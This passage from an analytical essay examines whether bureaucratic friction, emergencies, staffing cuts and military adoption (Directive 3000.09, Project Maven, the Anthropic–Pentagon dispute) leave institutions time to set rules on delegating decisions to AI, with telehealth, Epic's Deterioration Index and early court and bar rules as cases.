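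Other officials at the conference had different priorities. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun, saying the adult remains responsible. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health described building controls on data and spending into the systems that run AI, and Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress called active governance essential. Neither rejected Rojas's point about staffing outright, but both described agencies still putting effort into oversight.

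One official's remark shows how a staffing decision could undermine OMB's fifth minimum practice without anyone changing the memo, but it does not show that the Agriculture Department, let alone the whole government, has abandoned human review. A chief AI officer short of reviewers might also seek a waiver by arguing that human oversight had become an unacceptable obstacle to critical work.

Security reviewers are vulnerable to cuts as well. Dudley reports that the small federal office that checks the security of cloud services was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. Suppliers also pay the outside assessors who examine their products, which gives the assessors a conflict of interest. A smaller review office might approve products more slowly, or it might examine them less carefully. Cuts can therefore slow adoption or speed it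 up, depending on whether the agency still insists on the review.

In the earlier model's slow-growth example, a rule that took six years arrived two years before lock-in. Suppose staff cuts raise yearly growth in adoption from 5 percentage points to 10, because the remaining employees need help. Suppose they also lower the lock-in threshold from 40% to 30%, because fewer people could take the work back. Lock-in would then come after three years, three years before the rule.

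### The case for central purchasing

Agencies have good reasons to buy AI centrally and at a discount. Laura Stanton, the GSA official then in charge of federal purchasing, argues that separate purchases leave agencies with duplicate products, different contract terms and less bargaining power. GSA says its OneGov agreements include standard terms on support, security patches and access controls. A small agency without an AI lawyer gets the same terms as a large one. GSA also credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, although a discount saves money only to the extent that agencies would otherwise have bought the product.

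Stanton also says that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long acquisition. This resembles Collingridge's advice to choose options with low fixed costs, since an agency that drops a $1 tool loses only the $1 it paid. But Collingridge also recommended taking small steps and keeping alternatives available. Offering similar tools to millions of employees in the same year makes it harder to learn from the first offices to use them and leaves fewer offices that still work without AI.

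Approved tools can also replace unapproved ones. A 2026 Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop found that 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organization had not sanctioned. An agency that provides a chatbot can control where its data goes and keep records for auditors. Withdrawing the approved tool might send staff back to personal accounts. The survey suggests that cheap official access had not eliminated unapproved use, but it does not show that OneGov reduced it, because it gives no earlier figure for the same workers.

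However, central purchasing can make responsibility less clear. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that a contractor's duties should be tied to what the agency needs it to do. If GSA negotiates the general terms and another agency uses AI to process claims, each may expect the other to hold the supplier accountable for errors. As the central buyer, GSA could require features that support human control, such as the log of omitted documents that Niu recommends, but the standard terms it has publicized mainly concern price, support and security.

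## Emergencies that suspend the usual checks

Orders, discounts and staff cuts weaken friction over months or years, but an emergency can remove it in days. The skeptic's second premise, that friction lasts, must therefore also hold during emergencies. An institution that needs a decade to write its rules will probably face at least one crisis before it finishes.

### Why caution gives way

In ordinary times, the checks back each other up. A hospital tool that escapes FDA review may still face slow purchasing and doctors who fear lawsuits. An emergency can weaken all these checks at once. The FDA can authorize an unapproved medical product on evidence that it may work, and agencies can sign urgent contracts without full competition. Under a 2005 law, the health secretary can also protect those who make or use emergency medical products from most lawsuits. The US government used all three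 powers in 2020.

Emergencies also change how much harm waiting does. Suppose a hospital needs eight weeks to test a warning tool that has a 70% chance of working. If the tool is flawed, using it untested will harm 20 patients before anyone notices. With enough doctors on the ward, a working tool saves one patient a week, because doctors spot most problems themselves. Waiting then means 5.6 fewer patients saved on average (70% × 8 × 1), while skipping the test means 6 harmed (30% × 20), so the hospital should test. If half the doctors fall ill and a working tool would save four patients a week, waiting means 22.4 fewer saved. The hospital should now skip the test, unless a flawed tool would harm about 75 patients or more. A flawed tool might harm that many, since overstretched doctors are also less likely to catch its mistakes.

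The economist Robert Higgs explained in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) why emergency measures outlast emergencies. Governments grow quickly during wars and depressions and shrink afterward, but not all the way back, a pattern Higgs calls the ratchet effect. *Government Growth*, also by Higgs, gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs 2009) attributes the pattern to people inside and outside government who use a crisis to obtain agencies, laws and court rulings that serve their aims, some of which remain. The F. A. Hayek Program at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, stresses that in Higgs's account, what lasts depends partly on public beliefs about government, not on the crisis alone.

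Higgs was writing about the growth of government, so applying his argument to AI takes an extra step. People who start using a tool under an emergency waiver then have a reason to oppose the return of the old rule.

### Telehealth in Medicare

Telehealth, medical care by video or phone, shows in unusual detail what happens when a health system drops its restrictions overnight, although it leaves decisions with the doctor rather than delegating them to AI. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, used to pay for telehealth mainly when patients lived in rural areas and traveled to an approved clinic. In March 2020 the health secretary waived many of these limits. The health department also relaxed its enforcement of privacy rules for video calls, according to CMS (2021), the agency that runs Medicare.

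The share of eligible patients in traditional Medicare who used telehealth rose from 6.9% in the first quarter of 2020 to 46.7% in the second, according to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026). ASPE, the health department's research office, found in *Medicare beneficiaries' use of telehealth in 2020* (2021) that telehealth visits rose 63-fold, from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020.

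Telehealth use then fell for years. According to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), the share of patients with at least one telehealth service was 48% in 2020, 34% in 2021, 25% in 2023 and 23% in 2025. The number of users dropped by 57%, although the waivers were in force for nearly all of that time. Most of the fall therefore came from patients and doctors choosing to return to office visits.

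At most about 3% of eligible patients used telehealth in 2019, counting every visit as a different patient. The share in 2025 was more than seven times as high. KFF describes current use as nearly twice the level before the pandemic, but its baseline is the first quarter of 2020, which includes the first weeks of the waivers.

The waivers were supposed to end with the public health emergency. Ferrante and Goodman (2022), in *Congress Extends Telehealth Flexibilities*, explained that CMS had no authority to continue most of them after that without a new law. Congress has since extended them six times:

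| Extension | New end date |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 151 days after the emergency ended |
| December 2022 | December 31, 2024 |
| December 2024 | March 31, 2025 |
| March 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Early 2026 | December 31, 2027 |

The December 2022 law, which McDermott Will & Emery's *2023 Consolidated Appropriations Act Extends Select Telehealth Flexibilities* summarizes, tied the waivers to a calendar date instead of the emergency, so they continued after the emergency ended in May 2023. Later extensions lasted only months, according to Panacea's *Overview of Telehealth Rules, Extensions, and the Future of the Program* (2025) and National Law Review's *Congress Creates Yet Another Cliff for Medicare Telehealth Extensions* (2025). Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* (2026) reports that the latest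 extension runs for almost two years and retroactively covers a short gap.

Congress once let the waivers lapse for six weeks, during the government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025. PYMNTS reports a Brown University finding that telehealth visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24% in the first 17 days of October, compared with the previous three months. Mental health care was still covered because Congress had made that coverage permanent, and some doctors probably kept offering telehealth because they expected Congress to pay them later, which it did.

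Users have also organized to keep the waivers, which largely fits the ratchet argument. ASHA (2026), the professional association for speech and hearing specialists, credited its advocacy for the latest extension and is seeking a permanent one. ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, met with 35 congressional offices in June 2026 to ask for a permanent extension. Suppliers have defended related payments too. CMS had planned to stop paying for remote patient monitoring by outside companies in January 2027, but postponed the change to 2029 after an industry outcry (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*).

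The waivers were not necessarily a mistake. KFF cites a federal review which found that only 0.2% of providers who billed for telehealth in the first year billed in ways that posed a high risk to Medicare. Congress also kept the power to end the waivers. But it has extended them at each deadline, so an end date in an emergency rule is weak protection once millions of people rely on the rule.

Telehealth also complicates the earlier model, in which lock-in came when AI made 40% of a sector's decisions. Within one quarter, more than 40% of patients were using telehealth, but most of them later returned to in-person visits because doctors still had offices. If a benefits agency adopted AI to a similar extent in a crisis and then let its caseworkers go, the change would be much harder to reverse.

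### The Deterioration Index

Hospitals went further in the same months and relied on a prediction tool that nobody had properly tested on COVID-19. Epic had built the tool, called the Deterioration Index, before the disease existed. It uses measurements such as breathing rate and blood potassium to score how likely a patient is to get dangerously worse, and it updates the score every 15 minutes.

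In April 2020 the health news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index to predict which COVID patients would become critically ill, though many were still struggling to find out whether it worked. Hospitals would normally try such a tool on hundreds of patients and refine it before changing how they deliver care, according to the summary in KFF Health News' *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, called its use before validation "pandemic exceptionalism" in KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*.

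Epic told KFF Health News that it had validated the model with data from more than 16,000 COVID patients in 21 organizations. In its announcement, Epic wrote that 21 organizations were using the model for more than 16,000 COVID patients. If these are the same patients, hospitals were testing the tool on people whose care it could already influence.

Some hospitals were more cautious. NYU Langone planned to test its own COVID model for four to six weeks by showing alerts only to the doctors of randomly chosen patients. Stanford did not use AI to manage its COVID inpatients, but it was under less pressure because its region had not seen the expected surge of patients. The emergency made it easier to skip testing, but NYU Langone's plan suggests that hospitals could still test.

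*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) examined 392 COVID hospitalizations at one academic medical center between March and May 2020. In 103 of them, the patient died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. The deterioration index had an area under the curve of 0.79. At a high alert threshold, 74% of the patients it flagged got worse, with a median warning of 24 hours, but it flagged only about 40 of the 103 patients who got worse (39%). A doctor could reasonably take a high score seriously but could not assume that a patient who scored below the threshold was safe.

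Later results were mostly similar. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined seven studies of the index and found an average area under the curve of 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests. The figures for its three groups of COVID patients were 0.63, 0.79 and 0.80. The review excluded studies of what happened after hospitals acted on the scores, so it does not show whether the index saved lives.

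The risk the hospitals took therefore turned out better than it might have. Epic's sepsis model, from the same company and often used in the same hospitals, did much worse than advertised, and in April 2020 hospitals had little published evidence on whether the index would too. Undark (2021) reports that Epic expanded the index's use during the pandemic and that by May 2021 hundreds of hospitals displayed it on every admitted patient's chart. Michigan Engineering's *Open-source patient model tops industry standard* reports that University of Michigan researchers later built an open-source alternative that was over 21% more accurate across 12 other hospital centers. A hospital that adopts the first available tool in a crisis may still be using it when a better one appears.

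### Crises that add checks

Some emergency technology does disappear. In May 2020 Apple and Google released software that let health agencies' apps warn people who had been near someone infected. England and Wales closed their app in April 2023, and Germany suspended its app that June. The contact records stayed on people's phones, so health agencies had no large database to protect, and no profession earned its living from the apps. Singapore's system, by contrast, gave the government access to contact data when someone tested positive. In January 2021, less than a year after the system launched, the government disclosed that police could use the data in criminal investigations, and Parliament then limited this to serious crimes.

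Other crises have created lasting rules. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a pilot rule that paused trading in a large company's stock if its price moved 10% in five minutes, and regulators eventually made its successor permanent. After the crash, regulators also tightened the separate halts for the whole market. In March 2020, the same month that Medicare dropped its telehealth limits, those halts stopped trading four times.

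Drug law changed in a similar way after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, and in October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The United States had largely escaped the harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug without better safety data, and Americans could see what her delay had prevented.

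Whether an emergency loosens or tightens checks seems to depend on what people blame for the harm. In March 2020 an existing rule kept patients at home from reaching their doctors, so dropping it brought immediate relief. In 1961 and 2010 the rules had failed to stop a product or practice that harmed people. If an AI system wrongly cut off benefits for thousands of families, the scandal might lead to new checks. A war would create pressure to suspend checks, and so would a flood of claims that AI could clear, as the failures of state unemployment systems in 2020 suggest.

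Preparation also helped, because neither Congress nor the SEC had to start from nothing. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a drug bill months before the thalidomide scandal broke, and stock exchanges had used market-wide halts since the late 1980s. The ratchet can also preserve a check once it exists. Higgs lists the SEC among the lasting results of the Great Depression. These cases show that a crisis doesn't always leave weaker rules behind, but they are too few to show how often it leaves stronger ones.

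### Sahoo's model of lost capacity

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, makes a similar claim about a world with human-level AI. In this account, AI systems that favor whatever draws attention give visible crises priority over slow, hidden risks. Governments then move money and experts from prevention to emergency response, and the loss of expertise leads them to delegate more decisions to AI.

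The model measures capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what AI recommends. With Sahoo's main estimates, the rule for each year is:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if capacity goes unused)

Suppose an agency starts with a capacity of 100, delegates half its decisions and leaves its own judgment unused. Its capacity falls by 13% a year, to about 50 after five years. Sahoo reports that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 12 years if capacity falls faster and 40 to 50 if it falls more slowly.

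The shared endpoint follows from the equation, although Sahoo treats it as evidence that the result is robust. Nothing in the equation can raise capacity. At best, an institution can keep the capacity it has, by delegating nothing and keeping its staff in practice. Changing the rates of loss therefore changes how long the decline takes but cannot produce a recovery. Sahoo also reports that a full redesign of government, including protected budgets for prevention, would let capacity recover. The published equation cannot produce that result, so the result must depend on something outside the equation.

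If the same agency also regained 13% of its missing capacity each year through hiring and training, and held delegation at half, its capacity would settle at 50 instead of falling toward zero. The 13% rate is an assumption of the model, and it would take evidence to show whether real agencies rebuild that fast.

Sahoo's historical test does not provide that evidence. Sahoo reports that federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and describes this as a drop from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, which makes $150 billion closer to 5%. Even a correct figure would measure budgets, which can shrink for many reasons, and would be weak evidence of whether officials had lost the ability to decide.

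The paper's proposed indicators are more useful. They include how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations. An agency could start recording both before its next emergency. A fall in challenges would be ambiguous, though, because officials also object less when the recommendations improve.

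## Military use of AI

Armed forces prepare for war, so they already have detailed rules about who may order the use of force. This might make defense the most likely sector to settle who has authority over which decisions before it depends on AI. But defense also has the strongest reason to delegate decisions to AI, because an army can lose if its enemy makes decisions faster. The Pentagon wrote a rule on autonomous weapons before it had many of them. Much of the AI it has adopted since then is software that the rule barely covers.

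### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense set its current rule in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revises a policy first issued in November 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets on its own, such as a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an officer, attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

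Both types must pass realistic tests and let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Before the second approval, the officials must confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that trained operators can understand it and switch it off.

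Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. They include supervised systems that protect bases and ships by shooting down incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive lets senior officials decide which autonomous weapons the military builds and fields, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that American policy contains no rule that a human must be in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one.

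The phrase about human judgment comes from Department of Defense *Directive 3000.09* (2012), and the research center CNAS (2023) notes that the revision left it unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the ambiguity is deliberate. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. A ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile, while officers planning to bomb a building may have days. But the directive sets no minimum requirements even for a planned attack, such as how long an officer must spend on it or what evidence the officer must see.

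The directive also leaves unclear how long a human's choice of target remains valid. In an example from Tan, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a particular formation that an operator has selected, but not tanks in general. It does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

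In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had needed the review in the directive's first seven years, or officials had waived it. The directive is still a good example for skeptics, because the Pentagon wrote it before it had a crisis to respond to. But if no weapon had gone through the review by 2019, the early years offer little evidence of whether officials would ever use it to stop a weapon they wanted.

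President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not specify whether the phrase about human judgment should stay. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Annual reviews could keep the directive current, but they would also give officials a chance to weaken it every year.

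### Software that ranks targets

Software that searches drone footage for vehicles, proposes targets and ranks them, but does not fire anything, can fall entirely outside the directive, which applies only to weapon systems. If the Pentagon treated the software as part of a weapon, the weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous and so would not need senior review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out potential targets and prioritize selected ones, provided that an operator controls the decision to select them.

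How the directive applies therefore depends on what it means to select a target, and *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) finds no authoritative or generally accepted answer. Suppose software examines 5,000 buildings and recommends ten, and an officer approves all ten in five minutes. Under the directive, the officer selected the targets. But the software rejected the other 4,990 buildings, and the officer probably never looked at them. The officer has formal control over the strike, but that control is effective only if five minutes is enough to find a mistake.

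*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but it would be hard to decide which software counts as a weapon, because the same software may also track fuel and plan supply routes. Under the current directive, a substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review. If the Pentagon applied that rule to targeting software whose supplier replaced the model every few months, the three officials would either delay the updates or start approving them with little scrutiny.

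### Project Maven and GenAI.mil

The best-known targeting software came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but let its contract lapse because employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff turn a detected object into a target. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed about 20 people to match the targeting performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army that organized its staff this way would need about 100 times as many people to return to the old method at the same pace.

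Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that one operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes. In the corps's tests, Maven's algorithms correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. Those accuracy figures are old for this technology, but they show that the Army was adopting Maven while soldiers were still better at identifying tanks.

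General chatbots spread faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that initially offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff and contractors. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted more than one million users. This shows how quickly it can distribute AI once it has approved a tool, but not how much authority it delegates, because an officer who asks for help with a leave form and one who drafts an attack plan each count as one user.

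The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aimed to create an "AI-first" fighting force. It called for staff to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and set up a board that could waive internal requirements that slowed AI adoption. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment," according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

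The same article describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which come from a memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the tool once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

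On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command, a top-level headquarters like those that run American operations in the Middle East or the Pacific. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) lists it among several announcements in the same speech. Each service will also create its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo two months later set a target for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

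### The strikes on Iran

The largest test of these tools so far is the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the southern city of Minab. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the strike.

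Officials have given the press a partial explanation. The New York Times reported in March that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, officers had set the target using outdated intelligence. The school building stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Newsweek, also citing officials, lists ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI as further causes. These accounts are plausible, but the officials may want to shift blame to another office or to the software.

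Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web. Palantir's and Amodei's statements could both be true even if AI contributed to the mistake, because software can accurately pass on an old record and an officer can approve it without checking its date. Amodei's answer also suggests that a supplier may be unable to find out what its model did inside a classified system.

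At a rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a new target comes up every 86.4 seconds. The number of people who reviewed the targets is not public, so the time available for each review depends on an assumption:

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per target if one person checks it | Time per target if two people check it separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
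| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

With ten reviewers working continuously, each target could get about 14 minutes. This may be enough to compare the file with a recent satellite image, but probably not to order and study new surveillance. A hurried reviewer may also rely too heavily on the software's ranking, as participants did in the experiments on automation bias.

The table does not show that anyone rushed the Minab decision. Planners usually prepare many targets before a war begins, and they may have studied some of them for months. If so, they were short of time for the final check that each file was still correct. A building can become a school after an analyst has finished studying it, so a list of 1,000 targets needs 1,000 such checks just before the attack.

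### The case for faster tools

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Better tools can make more precautions feasible. Software could compare every target with the latest satellite images and flag a playground that had appeared since the last review. If outdated intelligence did cause the Minab strike, such a check might have prevented it. Trump argues in his June memorandum that AI can allow precise operations that reduce harm to civilians.

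People also made such mistakes without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps and databases. In 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after analysts misread the movements of an aid worker. A fair assessment of AI has to compare it with this record. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the debate on autonomous weapons includes "phantom concerns" that come from misunderstanding the technology and military operations. It points out that the usual definition of such weapons covers ordinary systems that have existed for decades.

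Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI let staff sort through large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to strike. Faster analysis could give those humans more time to think. By the Bloomberg figures, Maven saved an operator 75 seconds per target. The operator could spend that time checking the same 30 targets an hour more carefully, or use all of it to approve 80 an hour instead.

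AI can make each strike more accurate and still lead to more mistakes overall if it also increases the number of strikes. Suppose a force without AI strikes 200 targets a day and 2% are wrong, or four a day. If AI cuts the error rate to 1% but the force strikes 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten mistaken strikes a day. The total for the war could still fall if the faster attacks ended it sooner. But no public data compare American strikes with and without Maven, so the claim that it has reduced civilian harm is untested.

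The benefit also depends on having people whose job is to look for civilian harm. Software that flags a possible school is of little use if nobody has the time or authority to remove the building from the target list. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon planned to close the offices it had created to look for such harm.

### Anthropic's contract limits

In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose by contract some of the limits the directive leaves out. The company had signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was already running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Under the January strategy, however, officials had to put language allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days.

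Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a profile of anyone. It did not object to most military work and offered to help the Pentagon research more reliable autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that it planned neither of the forbidden uses. It objected that the government, which answers to voters and courts, should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that a company should not be able to interfere with an operation.

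Both sides had a reasonable case. A private company that can block a military operation has power that nobody elected it to hold. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and no American law generally requires a person to select each target. Pentagon policy doesn't require this either, and the Pentagon can change that policy.

The two sides failed to agree by Hegseth's deadline of February 27. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of military contracts. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude reportedly still running inside Maven. The model was too embedded in military work to remove immediately, and the six-month period gives a rough idea of how long switching takes even when a government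 badly wants to switch.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the supply chain designation. Government policy still moved against Anthropic's position. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict military AI that troops depend on. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the rule is widely considered a response to this dispute. The break was not complete, since GSA signed a new discount deal for Claude in October.

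OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline. The part it published allows the Pentagon to use its AI for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so later changes would not weaken it. But the restriction on autonomous weapons is weaker than it seems, because the 2023 directive does not require human control of every attack.

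A supplier can hold a customer to its limits only while the customer cannot easily switch, and the Pentagon had several other suppliers. Even if Anthropic had won, its limit on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied at Minab, because people gave the final approval in Maven.

### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to take up the subject. On November 21, 2026, they agreed in Geneva to continue the talks for two more years. Countries can use that time to suggest binding or optional rules, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

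About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026)). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, without success. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). If the Autonomous Warfare Command keeps to its schedule, it will have been operating for about a year when the two years end. Governments might still have to negotiate the rules at that point, and a binding treaty would also need ratification.

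The law of war already applies to armed forces, whatever weapon they use. It prohibits deliberate attacks on a school full of children, whether a person or a machine selects the target. But it mainly governs whom a force may attack and with what care, and it doesn't clearly require a person to choose the target.

Even a binding treaty might not cover software like Maven. Sari quotes the chair of the expert talks, whose definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. If an officer approves each target on a ranked list, the system would probably fall outside that definition, no matter how short the review is.

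Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty this way. The call for it came in October 1996, and they signed it in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Governments could agree on an autonomous weapons treaty just as quickly this way, but it would probably not bind the countries that build the most advanced of these weapons.

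## How quickly courts, bar associations and medical boards issued rules

Courts and professional bodies can write rules for their own members without waiting for a treaty or statute. If institutions use the time that slow adoption gives them, as the skeptic's third premise holds, these bodies should be among the first to act. Their response times can all be measured from November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

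A rule issued quickly may settle very little, so its content also matters. Some rules advise people how to use AI. Others require them to disclose its use or check its output. The strictest rules reserve a decision for a person, and the argument from slow adoption depends most on these.

### Rules for lawyers

Individual judges issued the first rules. On May 30, 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order for the cases in his court. Lawyers had to certify either that AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

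Three weeks later P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). He didn't need a new rule, because anyone who signs a filing in federal court already vouches that existing law supports it or that there is a reasonable argument for changing the law.

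The State Bar of California published guidance in November 2023, and the Florida Bar issued an ethics opinion in January 2024. The American Bar Association (ABA), which writes model rules for the states but cannot discipline anyone, followed in July 2024 with Formal Opinion 512. All three apply lawyers' existing duties to AI. Lawyers must understand the limits of the AI they use, review its work and protect their clients' secrets.

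Under California's guidance, lawyers also cannot delegate their professional judgment to AI, and the ABA opinion says they may not leave advising clients or negotiating their claims to AI alone. This language comes close to reserving decisions for people, but it does not specify how much of the thinking a lawyer must do. For example, a lawyer who skims an AI's settlement advice for two minutes and forwards it to the client has not left the advice to AI alone.

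### Rules for judges

Senior judges in England and Wales published guidance on AI for their colleagues in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. It holds judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name, and the first version advised against using chatbots for legal research or analysis.

American federal judges had no national guidance on AI until July 31, 2025, and that guidance is temporary. According to a letter from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases, recommends that judges and their staff independently verify everything AI produces, and suggests that courts consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools. The Administrative Office calls these general suggestions, so a judge who ignored them would not be breaking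 a rule.

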